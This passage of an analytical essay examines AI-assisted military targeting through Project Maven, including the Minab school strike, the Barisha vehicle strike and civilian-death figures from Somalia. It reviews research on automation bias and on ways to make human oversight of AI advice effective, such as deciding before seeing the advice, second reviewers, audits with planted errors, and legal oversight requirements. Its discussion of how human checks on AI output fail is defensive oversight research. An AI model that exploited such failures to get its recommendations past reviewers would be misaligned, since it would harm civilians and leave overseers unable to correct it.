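Investigators could establish that Maven made staff less careful only by comparing how often staff caught bad entries with and without it. Crootof notes that American forces also struck a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, after operators had interpreted ambiguous information to fit what they expected. She blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not it uses AI. But a flawed process has many more chances to kill someone when there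 are more than a thousand targets in a day.

Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but the public still doesn't know what role Claude had in this strike. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to search and summarise intelligence reports, but CBS could not verify whether anyone used it for this strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg didn't report otherwise.

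Nobody has published an account by the people who approved the strike, so their reasons remain unknown. Anonymous officials may blame human error to protect a valuable programme, or blame Maven to protect colleagues. The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it had not released them by 26 November. Investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April, according to Cohen. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

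The UN mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. Human Rights Watch (2026) had also concluded in March that accurate, guided munitions hit the site. These findings are evidence that somebody aimed at the building, but not that they knew it was a school. But the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a mistaken belief is no defence if they failed to make checks that were possible.

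### How long each target gets

An official told Katrina Manson, author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*, that the technology had raised the number of targets American forces could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and to as many as 5,000 with language models. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

On the first day, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, and most of the list existed before the war, so this rate doesn't show how long each target was reviewed. No published source gives the number of reviewers. A command would need 84 people, each working a twelve-hour shift, to give each of 1,000 targets one hour of one person's attention within a day, and 417 people to do the same for 5,000 targets.

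*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed, in training exercises with Maven, to make 1,000 decisions an hour with a targeting cell of about 20 people. If one person makes each decision, that allows 72 seconds per decision (20 × 60 minutes / 1,000). The goal counted decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one. An operator can safely dismiss an obvious mistake in a few seconds, but 72 seconds is too short to compare old satellite pictures with new ones or to search for a school's website.

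Relying on slower review by people alone is sometimes unrealistic because there is too much imagery. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Software that searches all of it may find a school that no person would have had time to notice.

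How people use the time that software saves therefore matters. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. If planning a strike takes minutes instead of hours, a commander could use the time saved for checking, but in Iran commanders seem to have used much of it for more strikes.

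### A vehicle in Barisha and the strikes in Somalia

The US military used Maven before the war in Iran. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

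The software correctly detected a vehicle. Like the label "rifle" on the gunner's screen, the detection gave no information about the intent of the people inside, which the commander had to infer during a raid. A more accurate detector would not have saved them, though a less accurate one might have by missing the vehicle. The record is limited. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, and Maven's part became public only in Manson's book.

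Early versions of Maven also made many detection errors. Manson reports that their accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data published in 2024 put a later version's overall accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. A system with that accuracy can still help by flagging something that nobody was watching.

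A single strike can't show whether Maven made American attacks more or less dangerous to civilians in general. Shabibi tried to find out by comparing Airwars's records for Somalia before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven there. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars's version of the article, describes Maven's introduction at an airbase used by American special forces. Bot Mutiny gives the counts in *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

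| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could be chance, since the difference is 6 or 7 percentage points and its margin of error is about 11.

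Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. But other changes came at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules there, which had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI.

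Shabibi acknowledges these other causes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. Comparing Somalia with a country where the rules were loosened at the same time but Maven arrived later would provide better evidence, if the military released the dates. The figures are evidence against a strong version of the optimists' claim. If Maven reduced civilian deaths in Somalia, the effect was too small to offset everything else that changed. But the figures don't establish that fewer civilians would have died without Maven.

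Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology helps protect civilians in war. That could be true of the present Maven system even if it was not true of the first version. In 2017 Maven mainly searched drone video, but by 2026 it combined many sources and recommended how to attack. This change also makes the Somali figures poor evidence about what happened in Minab.

### Which decisions get investigated

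People usually learn about an operator's decision because it ended in disaster. Petrov's decision is a rare exception, and even it took years to become public. Suppose an AI prevents 100 wrongful strikes in a year and causes 20. Journalists may investigate several of the 20, but they can't interview a family who never knew that a commander had considered bombing their house. The published cases would make the system look deadly, although it prevented 80 more wrongful strikes than it caused.

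Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. The Minab strike killed more than 100 children at a known place on the first day of a war, and it drew the attention of reporters, human rights groups and the UN. The two deaths in Barisha drew far less attention, and the public did not learn of Maven's role for almost seven years. Journalists may never hear about many smaller mistakes, or may have no way to find out that software was involved. We can't tell from the known cases which of these distortions is larger.

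Hindsight makes the decisions hard to judge. The analyst's note from 2019 turned out to be vital, but at the time it was one observation among a vast number. Whether the commanders were reckless to bypass the warnings about old intelligence depends partly on how many targets carried such warnings, which no public source reports. If only a few did, checking them would have caused almost no delay, but if most did, the commanders faced a harder choice between delaying the attack and accepting that some of the targets would be wrong.

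Reviews of many incidents avoid some of these problems. In a study that Crootof cites, which covered more than 2,000 incidents, experts attributed half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. They also found that more special operations succeeded as they harmed civilians less often. These findings suggest that better factual advice could save many lives, but they aren't evidence that a particular AI would supply it.

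Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check an answer afterwards, not from whether a human or a machine gave it. He said that civilian harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can make the same mistakes faster. To measure how well operators and AI decide together, the military would have to include in such checks random samples of the strikes nobody complained about and the targets somebody rejected.

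## Trials of ways to improve operators' judgement

An operator can make a mistake by believing a false label or by accepting a trade-off that somebody else built into the software. These failures need different remedies, because a gunner who learns to catch mislabelled cameras may still never ask how sure he should be before firing. Thinking hard about civilian deaths also may not stop a commander from bombing the wrong house. Most trials study factual errors, such as false labels, because researchers can count them.

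Trials of ways to improve operators' judgement have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, and the most common fields were education and business. This count doesn't account for the size of the studies, but it gives no reason to assume that a sensible-looking intervention will work.

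| Remedy | Mainly addresses | Tested on ethical choices made with an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | factual error | only incidentally |
| Showing the AI's reasons | factual error | yes, in trolley dilemmas |
| Questions instead of advice | both | no direct test found |
| Showing competing values together | unexamined value choices | one partial test |
| Ethics training | unexamined value choices | only without an AI |
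| A second reviewer | factual error | no direct test found |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and, with help from a simulated AI, chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it.

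These designs reduced overreliance compared with screens that immediately gave the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff who can change their own settings may switch the safeguard off. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's finding agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a finding first seems to have made them more attached to their own view, which reduces overreliance on the AI but increases underreliance.

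Whether deciding first improves results overall depends on how accurate the operator and the AI are. Suppose an operator is right in 80 per cent of cases and an AI in 90 per cent, with independent errors and only two possible answers. In 1,000 cases, only the AI will be right in 180 and only the operator in 80. If deciding first makes the operator keep their own answer in an extra tenth of these disagreements, they gain 8 correct decisions and lose 18. With an AI that is right only 70 per cent of the time, they gain 24 and lose 14. A screen that makes operators decide first can therefore improve results with one AI but worsen them when a more accurate AI replaces it.

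Answering first also does not guarantee independence, as Holbrook's students and Tossell's cadets showed. An operator with five seconds to respond may have no time to make a separate judgement.

### Showing how the AI reached its output

Explanations did little to help the hospital clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested with a biased AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. People have little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as much effort as solving the maze.

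A useful explanation for a strike would therefore let a reviewer verify it quickly, for example by showing the date of the intelligence beside an old and a new picture of the building. A statement that the system is 93 per cent confident gives the reviewer nothing to check. Even a good display helps only if people want to use it, and the commanders in Cohen's report on Iran bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date.

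The advice in the transparency condition of Tatasciore and Loft's experiment was also factual, because participants had to find the best vehicle for a mission. The experiment therefore can't show whether a clearer display makes people think harder about whom the mission might hurt.

Explaining moral advice can easily become another way to persuade people. ChatGPT's advice on whether to push a man off a bridge influenced people's views about as much without reasons as with them. In the Israeli experiments, features that explained the AI's recommendations made personnel less averse to them. This is an improvement only if personnel became more willing to accept sound strikes without also accepting more bad ones.

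### Asking questions and showing both sides

An AI can also ask the operator a question and leave the answer to them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* with 204 participants, who judged whether the reasoning behind socially divisive statements was logically valid. Participants spotted flaws more accurately when the AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong.

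This gives some support to Poszler and Lange's claim that AI should guide people's deliberation. However, an argument is either valid or not, and the AI had the correct answer when it wrote the questions. Asking a commander "Who else is in the building?" may expose a missing fact. But software can't have the correct answer to "Is this target worth three civilian lives?", and that wording can still steer the commander against a strike. Asking "Can you justify letting this man escape?" would steer the commander towards one.

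Presenting competing values together might reduce that influence. The screen could show that a strike would probably save ten soldiers but would probably kill three civilians, and that a smaller weapon would endanger fewer civilians but might fail. Wolff's third study came closest to testing this, since its participants sometimes heard opposing advice at the same time. Tossell's cadets heard opposing recommendations one after the other, so their changes of mind don't show what a balanced display would do.

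Researchers could test such a display without deciding which choice is right, by showing everyone the same two considerations but reversing the order for a random half. If people are weighing both, the order should make little difference. The trial would need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point gap between the groups, assuming about half of people choose each option. That is several times as many as in most of the studies of cadets.

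A small gap would show that the display doesn't push people towards whatever they read last, but not that their choices are wise or that the designer listed the right considerations. A designer whose screen compares soldiers with civilians but leaves out the option of waiting has already made part of the operator's decision.

### Training

Training can teach operators how the machine fails or what their own duties are. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the first kind in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency, but the researchers thought it might not be enough to prevent it.

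Telling people about automation bias has a narrower effect. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that training on the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning to distrust the label "rifle" reminds a gunner to recheck the stranger's hands, but does little to make the gunner look for a second man the software has not marked.

The best field evidence on ethics training predates today's AI advisers. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), Warner and colleagues assessed a programme for an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Leaders showed film clips and led discussions about them. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 others about three months after it.

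| Soldiers' answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

These changes are large and involve conduct as well as opinions. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so a quieter period in the war or a change in what soldiers were willing to admit could explain part of them. The training also dealt mostly with conduct that soldiers already knew was wrong. Deciding whether three civilian deaths are excessive is a different problem, and the later studies of AI-assisted strikes have not tested whether such training helps operators with it.

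The Pentagon has lost much of its capacity to provide such training. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had given basic instruction to 212 people from military commands and other agencies before its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). By contrast, an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that the number of people using the targeting platform had doubled from about 50,000 since January.

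### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of wrong targets independently, only 9 per cent will get past both, but 30 per cent will still get through if the second reviewer trusts the first. Skitka and colleagues tested whether a second person helps by comparing two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong prompts and to miss events that the automation had not flagged.

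Having two people review a target at the same screen may fail because they see the same prompt and each expects the other to check it. An institution could have them work separately, hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, and withhold the AI's recommendation from one of them. With 1,000 targets a day and an hour for each review, adding the second review raises the number of reviewers needed from 84 to 167.

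A second opinion could help more with value choices than with factual ones, because disagreement would reveal a judgement that the first reviewer hadn't noticed making. Two officers may agree that a strike will kill three civilians and still disagree about whether to order it. The institution would then need a rule for settling such disagreements. Requiring both officers to approve makes wrongful strikes rarer but also blocks more justified ones, so choosing that rule is itself a value judgement about which mistake is worse.

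### Measuring vigilance with inserted errors

An institution can find out whether operators catch mistakes by planting some. Airport security does this with software that adds images of imaginary weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener afterwards whether they found them. A similar audit of targeting would work as follows:

1. Specialists prepare cases whose correct answer they know, such as an old entry that lists a school as a barracks.
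2. Software mixes these cases into a realistic queue, and nobody tells the operator which they are.
3. The software records the operator's decision and removes the case before anyone can act on it.
4. The auditors compare how many planted errors the operator caught with how many correct entries the operator rejected.

The last comparison matters because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. An army would also have to run the audit in a training copy of the system unless it were certain that a planted target could never reach a weapon.

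Suppose an operator catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70 per cent. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish a mediocre operator from a good one, because the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. In a list of 1,000 targets with 50 wrong entries, such an operator might let through anywhere from about 7 to 26 of them.

If an operator catches 140 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent. But if one case in 100 is planted, the operator must review 20,000 cases to encounter 200 planted errors, which is nearly a year's work at 60 cases a day. Auditors can get an answer sooner by pooling results from many operators, though the pooled figure may hide a few who catch almost nothing.

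Planting errors more often makes an audit quicker but changes what it measures. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for target objects in images resembling luggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Operators who meet an error every few minutes will therefore look more vigilant than they would on an ordinary day. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the specialists who write them think of the same mistakes as the people who wrote the checking procedures.

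Value choices usually have no correct answer to test against, but auditors can still test whether operators are consistent. They could show an operator the same case twice, weeks apart, with the AI's recommendation reversed or the family's nationality changed. If the decision changes while the facts that ought to matter stay the same, something other than those facts has influenced it. The test can detect unexamined influences but not whether the operator's values are good, since a consistently callous operator could pass.

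### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in medicine and public administration. As quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), it requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware of" their possible automation bias. The experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggests that awareness would prevent only some of the errors this bias causes.

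For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If legislators consider this requirement disproportionate, national law can waive it for police, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match could most easily get someone detained.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

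The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces they can readily understand. Because the directive is department policy, a defence secretary can replace it without an act of Congress. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies poorly to a platform like Maven, which recommends targets that a person then sends to a separate weapon.

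None of these rules sets the number of errors an operator must catch. Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing compliance. In the first, an auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that the operator attended a course. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) takes this approach, translating Article 14 into checks for a manual override and an audit trail. The second is to watch operators at work, for instance after planting errors, and measure whether they detect and correct faulty output.

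Checklists take little effort, but an operator who has a stop button and never presses it will pass. Direct tests need specialists and time, and their results may not hold at another hospital or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a direct test when the checklist leaves doubt. When lives are at stake, there is a case for starting with the direct test, because a system with inattentive operators would also pass the checklist.

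### Whether oversight rules protect people or the tools

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that these policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 of them and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. The policies rely on people to notice and correct bad output, and he concludes that people mostly can't do this reliably. Officials can still defend a controversial tool by saying that human oversight makes it safe. The agency then adopts a tool it should have repaired or rejected, and the operator takes the blame when it fails.

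Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public should then be able to review this justification. Under his proposal, people could still take part in the decision, but agencies should not treat their presence as proof of safety.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports his worry. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own biases still influenced those choices.

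In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Better explanations might help someone who hasn't noticed a pattern of discrimination, but not someone who has noticed it and thinks preventing it is somebody else's job. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs suitable intentions as well as knowledge of the situation and the power to change the result.

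Green's argument faces good objections. Allegheny's hotline staff caught many wrong scores, and the Colorado teams seem to have used scores to protect children, so people can sometimes do what the policies expect. Removing people could also be worse than keeping their imperfect oversight, since Allegheny's software on its own would have produced a much wider racial gap in investigations than the staff who used it. Green can accept both examples, because each rests on the kind of evidence he wants agencies to collect. A harder objection is that a small agency may be unable to pay for such a study, and while it waits, it will keep making decisions by an older method that is also untested.

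Ji objects to the whole emphasis on the operator. Even when a caseworker is well trained and has an excellent display, a family may still be unable to question how the system describes them. An appeal can supply facts that neither the caseworker nor the software had. But an appeal cannot help people killed by a strike, so in war the checking has to happen before the strike.

### More AI checks after Minab

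American commanders have tightened their checks since the strike on the school in Minab. On 26 May 2026, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, reminded his forces in a memo that the duty to protect civilians applied to every target nomination and strike. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) quotes a spokesman calling the memo a "general reminder". In March, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised "no stupid rules of engagement". An officer deciding whether to delay a doubtful strike could reasonably be unsure which message would matter more for promotion.

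The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so a false entry may remain there after Maven flags it.

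These measures address the factual error at Minab directly. Experts cited by The Decoder hope that automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. But there is no published trial of the new checks, and they could make reviewers less careful with everything the software doesn't flag.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 entries are wrong and reviewers working without the checker catch half, so 25 get through. With the checker, reviewers look only at flagged entries and catch 90 per cent of the wrong ones. If the checker flags 40 of the 50 wrong entries, reviewers catch 36 and 14 get through. If it flags only 20, they catch 18 and 32 get through, which is more than without the checker. The checker has to flag at least 56 per cent of the wrong entries for reviewers to catch as many as they would without it.

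Central Command could find out which case it is in by planting outdated entries and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with the checker on and off. The test would need to include errors that the checker is likely to miss, such as a clinic that appears on no public map.
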